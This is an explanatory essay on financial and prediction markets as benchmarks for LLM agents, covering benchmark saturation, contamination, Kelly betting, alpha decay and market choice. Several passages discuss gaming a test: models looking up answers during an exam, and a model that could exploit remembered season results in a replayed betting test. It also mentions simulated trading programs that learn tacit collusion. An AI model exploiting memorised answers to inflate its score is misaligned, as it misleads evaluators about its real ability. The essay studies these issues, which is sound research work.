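# Financial markets as a benchmark for LLM agents that gets harder over time

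## Why fixed benchmarks wear out, and why markets were proposed instead

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it has usually been a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A financial-market benchmark instead tests an LLM agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it look things up and take actions. The agent uses real or simulated money to trade shares, cryptocurrencies or bets on future events, and its score depends on its gains and losses.

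Proposals for market-based tests date from 2024 and 2025, when new models were nearing the maximum score on fixed benchmarks within a year or two of the benchmarks' publication. Markets seem well suited to this problem because traders who notice a wrong price push it back towards the right value by buying and selling, so the easiest profits disappear first. A test built on a market might therefore get harder as the models taking it improve, without anyone writing new questions.

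### How a fixed test fails

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this process in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

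A test without a maximum score can saturate too. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, in hours a human programmer would need. It estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and too few unsolved tasks remained to show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

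Contamination is the presence of a test's questions, answers or outcomes in a model's training data. LLMs learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a published exam or a forum thread about it can easily be included unintentionally. The model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. A model with web search may also find the answer online during the test. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's testing, the company addressed this for its model Claude Mythos Preview by blocking sources known to discuss the exam, having a second model read every transcript for signs of a looked-up answer, and marking the confirmed cases wrong.

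Benchmaxxing means tuning a model to raise its score on known benchmarks without a matching gain in real ability. The actual questions need not be in the training data, because training on thousands of close imitations can have the same effect. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) explains why the opportunity is hard to remove. The companies behind the leading closed models keep them on their own servers, so anyone who tests such a model has to send the company the questions. The company can then train on them, so the test is stale after one use. The post argues from motive and opportunity, and does not show that any company has done this. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* cites unnamed research in which slight changes to test questions produced radically different scores. Contamination and benchmaxxing would explain such a result equally well.

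The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Harder questions reduce saturation for a time but don't address contamination. Secret questions protect against contamination until they are first used to test a closed model. Unlike the other two problems, saturation sometimes occurs just because models have become good at the task.

### How fast it happens

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, published in early 2025 as a harder successor to tests like MMLU. The paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues, gave the best score on the full set as 8%. Lee gives a starting score of 13.4%, for OpenAI's o3-mini, and reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7%, according to the summary of Anthropic's testing in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Tools such as web search helped it reach that score, but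 it still got 56.8% without them, a steep rise from the early results.

FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, wore out faster, although the research institute Epoch AI had built it to last. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score rose during 2025 from 2% (or 24%, counting OpenAI's o3) to 40.7%. That October, the institute judged that the models then available could solve less than 70% of the problems. Between them, they had solved 57% at least once. By September 2026 the top score was 94%, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had been more bullish than most forecasters, but had expected only 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the institute announced a replacement that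 September, built from 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no one had solved as of August 2026.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the old recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts could finish within several hours and did better than models. Epoch AI considers this recipe obsolete because too few text-only, easily graded tasks of that length are still beyond leading models. The emblematic case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed difficult for unusually long but is now saturated.

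The advice is to give up at least one ingredient. Test makers can add pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, and the top models scored around 40%. Test makers can also lengthen the task, for instance to a long series of card games in which a player should improve with practice. They can accept answers that only a human judge can grade, such as the AI solutions that official judges graded at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Or they can aim above human experts, with unsolved problems or with optimisation tasks whose scale extends beyond the best human result. All of these take more time and money than the old kind of test.

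The examples don't include markets, but trading relaxes two of the four conditions, because it can run for months and no expert's performance sets a maximum score. It seems to keep the most convenient one, since anyone can read an account balance. Trading also spares the test maker the rising cost of commissioning harder tasks, because other traders supply the difficulty. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long its tasks take a human. At that rate, Lee calculates, a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 before any model has tried it.

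Fixed tests have defenders. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, points out that GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and saturated only in the winter of 2025, after lasting through the release of a new type of model. Burnham adds that even a benchmark that saturates on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. His colleague Tom Adamczewski favours tasks whose difficulty the test maker can increase at will. He built MirrorCode this way, asking models to rebuild existing programs, from ones of a few lines to very large ones, without seeing the source code. Yet models saturated many of the early tasks while the benchmark was still in development. The defence is still fair, because rapid wear is a reason to replace tests often. It is a reason to use markets only if they last longer and still give interpretable results.

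### Prices, returns and alpha

A market price works as a collective forecast. The clearest case is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract might pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, traders collectively put the candidate's chance at roughly 60%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which raises the price, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, which lowers it. A share price is also a forecast, though a less direct one, of the profits a company will earn over many years.

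To make money by skill, a trader needs a more accurate estimate than the market price. The trader's edge is how much closer that estimate is to the truth than the price is, before costs. Suppose the candidate's true chance of winning is 70% and the market puts it at 60%. A trader who estimates 68% is off by two points while the market is off by ten, so the trader's edge is eight points. The costs are fees and the spread, which is the gap between the price at which one can buy and the lower price at which one can sell at the same moment. These costs can wipe out a small edge.

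Market efficiency is the degree to which prices already reflect available information. In a very efficient market, an agent that reads an important news story will usually find that the price has already moved. Efficiency varies a great deal between markets, such as those for the shares of the largest companies and for a contract on an obscure local election.

A return is the gain or loss on a portfolio as a percentage of its starting value, and it is a poor guide to skill. Take an agent that starts with $10,000, puts $8,000 into a fund that holds the whole stock market, keeps $2,000 in cash, and then does nothing. Over the next six months the market rises by 10%. The fund holding grows to $8,800, the cash stays as it was, and the portfolio is worth $10,800, a return of 8%. That looks respectable, but the agent has predicted nothing. Its return is all exposure, the part that comes from holding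 the market or a known style of investment, such as growth stocks. Four-fifths of the money was in a market that gained 10%, and four-fifths of 10% is 8%. Alpha is what remains after the exposures have been accounted for:

alpha = return − exposure = 8% − 8% = 0

If the agent had traded often, gained nothing from it and paid $100 in costs, it would have finished with $10,700 and an alpha of minus 1%. A leaderboard that ranked agents by profit would still place it far above one that had held only cash. If the market had fallen by 10% instead, the agent would have lost 8% even without trading and ranked below the one holding cash, although neither agent's ability would have changed.

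### The proposal and its three claims

In an early version of the proposal, from 2024, an LLM would trade on Polymarket, a large prediction market, with little more than web search, a place to keep notes and the ability to run code. The argument for this was that contracts on elections, sport, science and celebrity gossip would test background knowledge, critical evaluation of evidence and reasoning about probabilities. Profit would also be easier for non-specialists to understand than a score on a doctoral-level chemistry exam. It has a natural zero, at roughly the average trader's result, and no maximum, so models could not bunch together at the top. There would be no answer key to leak into the training data, and any way to inflate the score would also be a way to make real money, so other traders should soon exploit it until the opportunity disappeared.

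In prediction markets, one trader's gain is another's loss, so the average result before fees is zero, which makes zero a natural baseline. But the stock market as a whole tends to rise over long periods, so an average performance in shares is the market's own return, as with the idle agent above.

In October 2025 the company Nof1 put the idea into practice with Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six LLMs traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that static benchmarks mostly measure pattern-matching and reasoning on fixed datasets, and leave out long-horizon decisions, adaptation and behaviour under risk. It adds that they are "quickly absorbed into training corpora". It proposes testing decisions in "real-world, dynamic, competitive environments" instead, and one stated aim of the contest was to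 move the culture of AI research in that direction. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bitcoin Magazine that markets are "the ultimate test of intelligence", but the company expected none of the models to do well in the first season and said that early successes might be luck.

The trading firm Susquehanna used nearly the same phrase in the title of a talk at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Nazari (2025), in *Financial Markets*, argued that trading combines prediction with action under real risk, and that it exposes how easily models overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of past data and fail when conditions change. On this view, markets are valuable because they reward systems that adapt as price behaviour changes.

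These statements combine three claims that can be true or false separately. One is that a market has no ceiling. This is true arithmetically, since a percentage score stops at 100 and profit has no upper limit. But METR's scale has no maximum either, and it stopped giving precise estimates once too few tasks remained that the best model could not do. A market can also be too hard. If prices are so accurate that no model has an edge, a model can do no better than never trade. Every model then finishes around zero, less costs, and the ranking is noise. To reduce this risk, the 2024 proposal recommended prediction markets, where obvious mispricings seemed more common than in stock markets.

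Another argument for markets is that nobody can memorise them. Prophet Arena, a University of Chicago project that has models forecast future events, relies on the same idea. A member of its team says in the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* that models will in time "memorize the answers to any static benchmark". They can't do that with events that haven't happened yet. The argument is hard to dispute for trading in real time, but it fails when testers use a past period, which a model may well have read about. It also doesn't address benchmaxxing, because a developer could train a model on old market data until it traded better without improving at anything else. And being impossible to memorise is not worth much alone, since nobody can memorise next week's coin tosses either, and a contest in predicting them would measure nothing.

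The boldest claim made for markets is that they get harder on their own, and it is the claim that the early statements support least. The 2024 proposal noted that the difficulty of beating a market depends on who else is trading and what is in the news, but listed this as a drawback because the difficulty would fluctuate. Azhang calls markets "dynamic, adversarial, open-ended", and Nazari speaks of changing conditions, but a test can have all these qualities without getting harder. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* proposes strategic games as another solution to memorisation and saturation. In these games models play each other, so their opponents get better as the models improve. A market would get harder in the same way only if the traders who correct its prices got better over time and were correcting the same prices that the models under test were trying to exploit.

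## Why a market gets harder as traders improve, and where that stops

Traders who profit from wrong prices also correct them by trading. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an issue of the finance newsletter Capital Gains, gives an example. A large investor sells a block of shares carelessly, in equal orders at regular intervals, and pushes the price down by 1% over a day although nothing about the company has changed. A trader who learns to recognise this kind of selling buys when the price has fallen by 0.5%, which stops the fall, and sells a few days later after a partial recovery. Anyone who then studies the price records will find dips of only 0.5%. Someone who still considers that worthwhile might start buying at 0.45%, earning less per trade than the first trader and leaving even less for the next.

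The trades also hide the opportunity from later researchers, who will see that regular sell orders hardly move the price and conclude that the orders are noise. The price hardly moves because other traders are already acting on those orders. An LLM agent has the same difficulty because it has to look for patterns in prices after competitors have removed the obvious ones.

A market gets harder as other traders get better at correcting its prices, so a test can get harder only if it uses live prices. An agent trading simulated money in a live market doesn't move prices, but it still faces prices that others have corrected. In a replay, models trade on recorded prices, which are fixed, so a replay of 2023 will be as hard in 2030 as it is today, however much traders improve.

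### How a better price lowers an unchanged model's score

The effect on a score is easiest to see with a single kind of bet. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, and it trades at fair odds, meaning that there are no fees and no bookmaker's margin. Three probabilities matter: the true chance of the event, p*; the chance implied by the market price, q; and the model's own estimate, p. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a football-betting test for LLM agents, give the bettor's expected growth per bet as

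g = D(p*||q) − D(p*||p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an estimated probability is from the true one. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

D(p*||q) = p* ln(p*/q) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*)/(1 − q))

D(p*||q) is the market's error. It is zero when the price q equals the true chance p*, and it increases as the price moves away from p*. It also equals the growth that a bettor who knew the true chance could achieve. The model's own error, D(p*||p), where p is its estimate, reduces that growth. The model has an edge, and makes money in the long run, only if its error is smaller than the market's.

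The growth g is the average change in the logarithm of the bettor's wealth, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. Logarithms are useful here because gains and losses multiply, so a bettor who loses half their money has to double the rest to break even.

The formula assumes that the bettor sizes bets by the Kelly criterion, the rule that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, which John Kelly published in 1956. If a winning bet earns r dollars of profit per dollar staked, the rule is to stake this share of one's wealth:

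f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

At a price of 50 cents, a winning bet earns a dollar for each dollar staked, so r is 1. A model that estimates the chance at 58% then stakes 0.58 − 0.42, or 16% of its money. Larger stakes can lose money even with a good forecast. Someone who knows that the true chance is 60% should stake 20% at this price. If they stake 40%, their wealth shrinks by about 0.24% per bet in the long run.

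Now suppose that the true chance is 60%, the model always estimates 58%, and only the market price changes.

| Market price | Market's error | Model's error | Kelly stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.01% | 0.08% | 16% on the event | +1.93% |
| 57% | 0.18% | 0.08% | 2.3% on the event | +0.10% |
| 59% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 1.7% against the event | −0.06% |

In a typical run of 100 such bets, the same model's money grows almost sevenfold at a price of 50%, grows by about 11% at 57%, and shrinks by about 6% at 59%. At 59%, the price is higher than the model's estimate, so the model bets against the event, which is the wrong side.

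The reward also falls faster than the mispricing, because the error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the truth. If the true probability is 60% and the price moves from 50% to 57%, the mispricing shrinks by 70%, from ten points to three, but the model's growth shrinks by 95%. Traders can therefore make a market test much harder by getting prices about as close to the truth as the tested models' estimates, even if those prices are still imperfect.

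### How fast returns have shrunk in practice

Alpha decay is the shrinking of a strategy's excess return as others find and trade it. The most thorough measurements of it predate LLMs. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) took 97 company characteristics, such as size or recent price rises, that academic studies had linked to later share returns. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the most promising fifth of shares and selling short the least promising fifth (selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls).

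The average return was 0.582% a month during the period the original study covered, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that allows for differences between the predictors, the declines from the original level are 26% before publication and 58% after.

Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns by luck, and these fade in new data whether or not anyone has read the paper. The 26% decline before publication is an upper limit on this effect, since a few traders probably knew about the findings early. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a cautious estimate of how much traders reduced the returns after publication. Other evidence fits this explanation. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, as did short selling of the shares expected to do poorly based on the findings. Returns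 also held up better for predictors that relied on shares that were risky or expensive to trade.

Traders compete profits away, but slowly and incompletely. McLean and Pontiff had an average of 13 years of data after each predictor of stock returns was published, and over that period the predictors still earned a little under half of their original return. This evidence doesn't support expecting a market test to get noticeably harder every few months.

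The effect of publication may also be overstated. According to Interactive Brokers' *LLMs and the Shortening Shelf Life of Copyable Alpha* (2026), an overview written by an outside vendor, Brogaard and colleagues found that returns fell mainly when trading became structurally easier and cheaper. The same overview describes a study by Birru and colleagues, which found that predictable returns were weaker in shares covered by analysts with access to quantitative specialists, and became stronger again when brokerages closed and that access shrank. This suggests that skilled traders make the market harder to beat, and that it can become easier again when they leave.

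The most cited evidence for LLMs comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023; last revised October 2025). They gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies, all from after the end of its training data, and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. Buying after good news and selling short after bad news earned 0.34% a day before costs. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, was a very high 2.97 over the whole period. The older GPT-3.5 reached 1.66 and most of the simplest models had negative ratios, so this market separated strong models from weak ones.

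The strategy's Sharpe ratio then fell steadily, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. It dropped by four-fifths in less than three years, while LLMs were spreading among investors. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this only "suggestive evidence", and they are right to be cautious. The highest figure covers a single quarter, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so its users can hardly have caused the largest drop, between late 2021 and 2022.

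Still, Lopez-Lira went further in an interview for i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, which reports that the basic strategy has probably stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. Efficiency also varied within the US market. Prices reacted quickly to earnings reports and clinical trial results, leaving little profit to be made, but kept drifting for a day or two after news of share dealings by company insiders. A test built on such headlines would therefore be much harder for some kinds of news than for others.

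More recent work shows that the decay is not complete. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) uses US company news up to January 2026 and tests only on items that appeared after the release of LLaMA-3, a family of freely downloadable models from Meta. LLaMA-3's reading of the news still predicted returns, and outperformed five older methods. The paper attributes this to news that is hard to interpret and to obstacles that slow traders down. LLaMA-3 was old by the end of that period and anyone could use it, so these obstacles must keep even traders with better models from eliminating some mispricings.

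A much faster rate of decay appears in Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, who calculate the half-life of a trading signal, meaning the time in which it loses half its value:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay that AI traders cause. δ increases with the share of investors who use AI and with the similarity of their predictions. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, the signal's half-life is 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and their predictions are similar enough to make δ more than twice θ, the half-life falls to 18 months. The 18-month figure is a prediction from these assumptions rather than a measurement, since Meng and Chen check the theory against simulated portfolios and fund returns, which they adjusted to resemble real filings.

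### Why prices stop short of the truth

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, restates their argument. If prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. But prices only become accurate because people do research and trade on it. The market therefore settles at a point where prices are just inaccurate enough for trading profits to cover the cost of research.

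Suppose that finding the error in a price costs $1,000 in research and trading on it would earn $800. Nobody does the research, so the price stays wrong. If an LLM can do the same research for $100, the trade becomes worthwhile. Traders then make similar trades until the remaining errors are worth less than $100 each, so cheaper research leaves smaller errors but doesn't eliminate them.

In a benchmark, the agent usually doesn't pay for its own research. Grady and colleagues put the cost of running a model like GPT-5.4 through one football season at about $2,000, and they don't deduct it from the agent's winnings. The agent can therefore profit from pricing errors that are too small to be worth researching for traders who have to pay. Such a profit would show that the model can find mispricings, but not that the winnings would cover the cost of finding them.

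Traders with an edge also have reasons not to use it fully. Capital Gains describes a hypothetical trader who can earn either $1 million a year from a signal, with a 50% chance each year that someone copies it, or $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. The second option may well be worth more over time, and a trader who chooses it leaves part of the mispricing in place.

Trading programs can learn similar restraint without anyone intending it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which well-informed programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs reacted less to their information than competition should have forced them to, which kept their profits high, although they had no agreement and no means of communicating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the two ways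 this happened. In some markets, the programs learned that aggressive trading would provoke retaliation, but this was possible only if prices were not too efficient to begin with. In others, the programs all learned the same overcautious habits, an effect that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity" and that persisted even in efficient markets. The simulations show that better-informed traders need not make prices more efficient, but they used simple learning programs, so they don't show that LLM traders behave this way in real markets.

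Real prediction markets contain pricing errors that have outlasted a great deal of trading. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest platforms, had handled more than $150 billion of trades in total by April 2026. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political contracts on these platforms often trade too close to 50%, so likely events are priced too low and unlikely ones too high. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that errors in sports contracts change in a regular way as the settlement date approaches. Such regular errors should be the easiest to exploit, but each may be too small to cover trading costs, or exploiting it may tie up money for too long.

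### When a market gets easier again

Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, from 2004, treats market efficiency as the result of evolution. Strategies spread while they are profitable and die out when too many traders use them. Traders adapt to the conditions they know, so when conditions change, prices can become less accurate until traders adapt again. On this view, a market test gets harder as traders adapt, but can become easier for a while after conditions change.

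In football, for example, home advantage shrank when pandemic rules kept crowds out of stadiums towards the end of the 2019–20 season, and forecasting models built on older matches became biased, as Grady and colleagues note. For a while, anyone who allowed for the empty stands could have an edge over anyone who relied on such a model. An AI agent tested in those months might have scored well because its competitors were temporarily worse. Stock markets have similar episodes. McLean and Pontiff cite earlier work in which the returns from buying recent winners rose, rather than decaying, after a well-known 1993 paper described them.

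Crowding can itself cause losses. According to Capital Gains, many funds had spread borrowed money across the same strategies before the "quant quake" of 2007. When some had to reduce their holdings, the others followed, and strategies that had looked unrelated lost money at the same time. An agent that had correctly identified underpriced shares would have lost money too, because forced sales pushed prices further from their proper values.

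Simonian goes further and argues that cheap information processing can create new mispricings. LLMs make it easy to test huge numbers of patterns, and many will look real by chance. If an investor tests 10,000 signals at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will seem significant even if none of them works. Other investors with similar models and data will find some of the same false patterns, and when they all trade on them, they push prices away from what the assets are worth. The price movement can even seem to confirm the pattern for a time. Research therefore remains expensive, but the main expense is now checking that a signal is real rather than finding it.

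Simonian also doubts that traders can always do this checking. Developers keep updating their models, so testing a signal from one version may take longer than that version lasts. Simonian illustrates this theoretical argument with simulations but does not measure how large the new mispricings are. The statistical part is hard to dispute, though. In a market test where many traders act on false patterns, a cautious agent that checks its findings might profit from their mistakes, even if it discovers nothing new.

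An agent can only profit from mistakes it doesn't share. Markets can reach sensible prices even when individual traders behave naively, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that this relies on the traders' errors being independent. Agents that use the same model, or models trained on similar data, may all be wrong in the same direction. In the growth formula, a model whose estimate p equals the price q has a growth rate of zero, however wrong the price is. A market dominated by LLM traders could therefore be inaccurate and still give the LLMs under test no way to profit.

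### When every model scores about zero

If a market is too accurate for any model to beat, every model scores near zero. The 2024 proposal *Prediction market trading as an LLM benchmark* chose Polymarket because of this risk. It predicted that even GPT-4o would find at least one profitable trade there, and that a model roughly as capable as GPT-5 would make some good trades and some bad ones and learn from them.

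The growth formula shows that accurate prices alone do not make the models' scores bunch together. Take two models that bet on the same contracts at fair odds, where the true chance is 60%. Model A estimates 58% and model B estimates 59%. If one subtracts A's growth from B's, the market's error cancels out:

g(B) − g(A) = D(p*||p of A) − D(p*||p of B) = 0.08% − 0.02% = 0.06%

B's bankroll grows 0.06 percentage points faster per bet, whether the market price is 50%, 57% or 59%. A more accurate price lowers both models' scores by the same amount, as long as both keep placing full Kelly bets on their own estimates.

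A sensible agent that finds that prices are more accurate than its own estimates should move its estimates towards the prices or stop betting. The better it understands its position, the closer its profit or loss will be to zero. In one run of the football test, GPT-5.4 worked out from its results that it had no edge and bet only pennies for the rest of the season. Grady and colleagues require at least one bet per matchday so that agents don't abstain, but they allow penny bets so that agents can preserve money. Someone looking only at the final balance couldn't tell whether a model had reasoned its way to this decision or had never tried.

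Trading costs have a similar effect. Suppose the price is 57% and costs are two points in either direction, so an agent can buy at 59% and sell at 55%. An agent that estimates 56% and one that estimates 58% will both decline to trade and score zero, although one estimate is closer to the truth.

Small edges are also harder to detect. In the example with the fixed 58% estimate, the expected profit reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 270 independent bets at a price of 50%, but only after about 1,500 at 57%. Alpha Arena, the 2025 contest with six LLMs, may have had this problem. The post *Zero alpha* simulated traders who bought and sold the same cryptocurrencies at random, with similar borrowing and trading frequency, and concluded that none of the six models had done better than chance. According to the post, it is hard to know whether the task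 was too difficult for any such model, the models were not yet good enough, or the set-up held them back.

Scores near zero can be permanent in a market, unlike on an exam, where a better model will eventually raise them. If investors adopt each new model soon after its release, its improvements make prices more accurate, and the next model has to beat those prices. Meng and Chen call this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in place. In the extreme case of their theory, where every investor uses similar AI, the net alpha from AI is zero despite heavy spending on it. Benchmark scores in such a market would show no progress even if models improved for years.

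Test makers could avoid this by forcing every model to bet in full on its own estimates. But the price would then cancel out of the comparison, as it did for models A and B. The ranking would depend only on which model's forecasts were closer to the truth, so the test would be a forecasting contest and wouldn't need a market.

### Is training for profit a way of gaming the test?

The original proposal relied on other traders to copy any trick that inflated a score until it stopped working. This requires a live market, where others can discover the trick. Even there, copying may be slow, since McLean and Pontiff found that nearly half the return remained years after the method was published in a journal. A replay has no such protection, because nobody is trading against the model, so the same trick works every time.

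An agent replaying past events can cheat by using what it remembers about them. In the football test, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered Burnley losing 3–0 at home to Manchester City, but it followed its statistical model, as its instructions required. Other uses of memory would be harder to spot. The 2023–24 season had unusually many goals and only 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97. An agent could use this memory to lower its estimates for draws and profit all season, without using the result of any particular match. Grady and colleagues saw no sign of such behaviour, and all the models they tested lost money on average.

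Training a model to trade well is harder to judge, since it may improve the abilities the test is supposed to measure. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In its benchmark, models read a company's earnings announcement and predict how the share price will react. The models predict in real time, and more than 2,000 companies announce earnings every quarter, so results accumulate quickly. The score is R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain. Without special preparation, LLMs combined with a standard measure of earnings surprise reached 11–16%.

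Koijen and Levy then used two automatic methods to improve the models' instructions based on past errors. One of them, GEPA, reduced the squared error by about 30% during training, mainly by correcting a general optimism in the predictions. It hardly improved the models' ability to tell good announcements from bad ones. The main lesson it added to the instructions was that investors already expect good results, so good results alone seldom raise the price. The other method, ACE, builds a rulebook from successes and failures, and it raised the R² of Claude Opus 4.5 to about 17–19%.

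Since the tests ran on new announcements, the improvement can't come from memorised answers. But the rules vary widely in quality. One is that investors have already priced in expected success. This is a sound general principle, and a model that learns it has learned something about markets. Another rule applies when a company has record margins thanks partly to precious metals, has had an equipment failure or similar problem, and has lost more than 15% of its sales in a major region. This reads like a description of one company's bad quarter, and it may never be useful again. Even the sound principle could stop working. If enough traders automatically discounted good news, it would become underpriced, and a model following the rule would be wrong.

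In a related experiment, Grady and colleagues drew up criteria for a good betting strategy with the help of professional bettors and showed them to Claude Opus 4.6 before it played. The model lost an average of 0.7% over three runs, compared with 11.2% over five runs without the criteria. The criteria include sound practices that would help in many other markets, such as staking less than the full Kelly amount and allowing for false positives, so sharing them is less clearly cheating than showing a model the marking scheme for an ordinary exam. However, the model no longer had to work out for itself what good betting requires, which was part of the test.

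Training can also produce a strategy that works only in the period it was trained on. A human specialist who attempted the same football task designed about 260 statistical features and kept fewer than ten, partly because several that had worked for a few seasons failed in the final check. Lopez-Lira and Tang found a related weakness in models trained directly on share returns. These had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on overnight news, where they could learn from more than 100,000 headlines, but only 1.71 on news released during the trading day, where they had about 26,000. GPT-4 reached 2.63 on the daytime news without any financial training. Where examples were scarce, general reading ability helped more than training on market data. A contest like Alpha Arena, with six cryptocurrencies on a single exchange and a decision every few minutes, is an even narrower target for developers. A model trained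 for it might learn little beyond that exchange's fees and trading patterns.

To find out what a developer's training has achieved, a test maker can freeze the trained model and run it on a later period and in a different market. Good results in both would be strong evidence of general skill. A bad result in the later period is ambiguous, because the model may have overfitted to past data or competitors may have copied a method that worked. McLean and Pontiff's design also helps tell these apart. If the score drops as soon as the training period ends, before outsiders could know the method, the model had probably overfitted. If the score drops only after the method becomes public, competition is the likelier cause, and the model may be as capable as before.

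## Choosing a market: how much mispricing the test needs

A trading test needs a market with pricing errors that a good model can find and that a trader could have exploited with real money. If prices are too accurate, the test measures at most whether a model refrains from trading. If they are too inaccurate, a model may profit from stale prices, or from offers worth a few dollars that would have disappeared after one purchase.

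The 2024 Polymarket proposal predicted that stock markets would be too accurate for LLMs to beat, because the vast majority of people with internet access can't consistently make money in them. Prediction markets seemed to have pricing errors obvious enough for a model to find.

Later tests support only part of this. Prediction markets do contain large, regular errors, but most models have still lost money trading on them. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026, and they lost between 16% and 31%. From February the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the contracts on offer, and lost only 1.1% on average. Grok 4.1 Fast finished last on Kalshi after making 129 trades. It ranked first on Polymarket with a return of exactly zero, but it made no trades there, so that ranking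 is not evidence of how well it forecasts.

### Four kinds of market

Shares in large companies are cheap to trade and hard to price better than the market does. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) reports that a buyer of liquid US shares typically pays less than 0.1% above the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. But shares never settle at a true value, so a test has to stop at some date and use that day's prices. They also rise and fall together, so 50 shares held for a month provide far fewer than 50 independent results. Earnings announcements help because each one brings news about a particular company.

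A perpetual future is a contract that follows the price of an asset, such as bitcoin, and never expires. Traders put down a deposit and can hold a position several times as large, but the exchange closes the position if losses use up too much of the deposit. Since no expiry date forces the contract's price to match the asset's, traders make funding payments to each other. When the contract trades above the asset, those betting on a rise pay those betting on a fall, which encourages selling and brings the contract's price back toward the asset's. Traders make these payments every eight hours, according to Robinhood's *Perpetual futures fees*, and every hour on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, according to Hyperliquid Community Docs' *Funding*.

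LLM agents have not done well in crypto markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) and a later group that traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall, and the second lost money overall. Accurate prices or weak agents could explain these results. Major coins also tend to move together, so trading six of them does not amount to six independent forecasts.

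Prediction markets and sports betting have the advantage that every bet ends with a known outcome. Sports bets usually settle at the end of the match (*Integrity at Stake*, 2026). On Kalshi, many contracts last only a day, such as those on tomorrow's highest temperature in a city, while others run for months. A distant settlement date ties up money, so *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible trades by expected return per month. By this measure, a bet expected to earn 10% in five days is better than one expected to earn 50% in 60 days.

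| Market | Accuracy of prices | Independent outcomes | Time to settlement | Liquidity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
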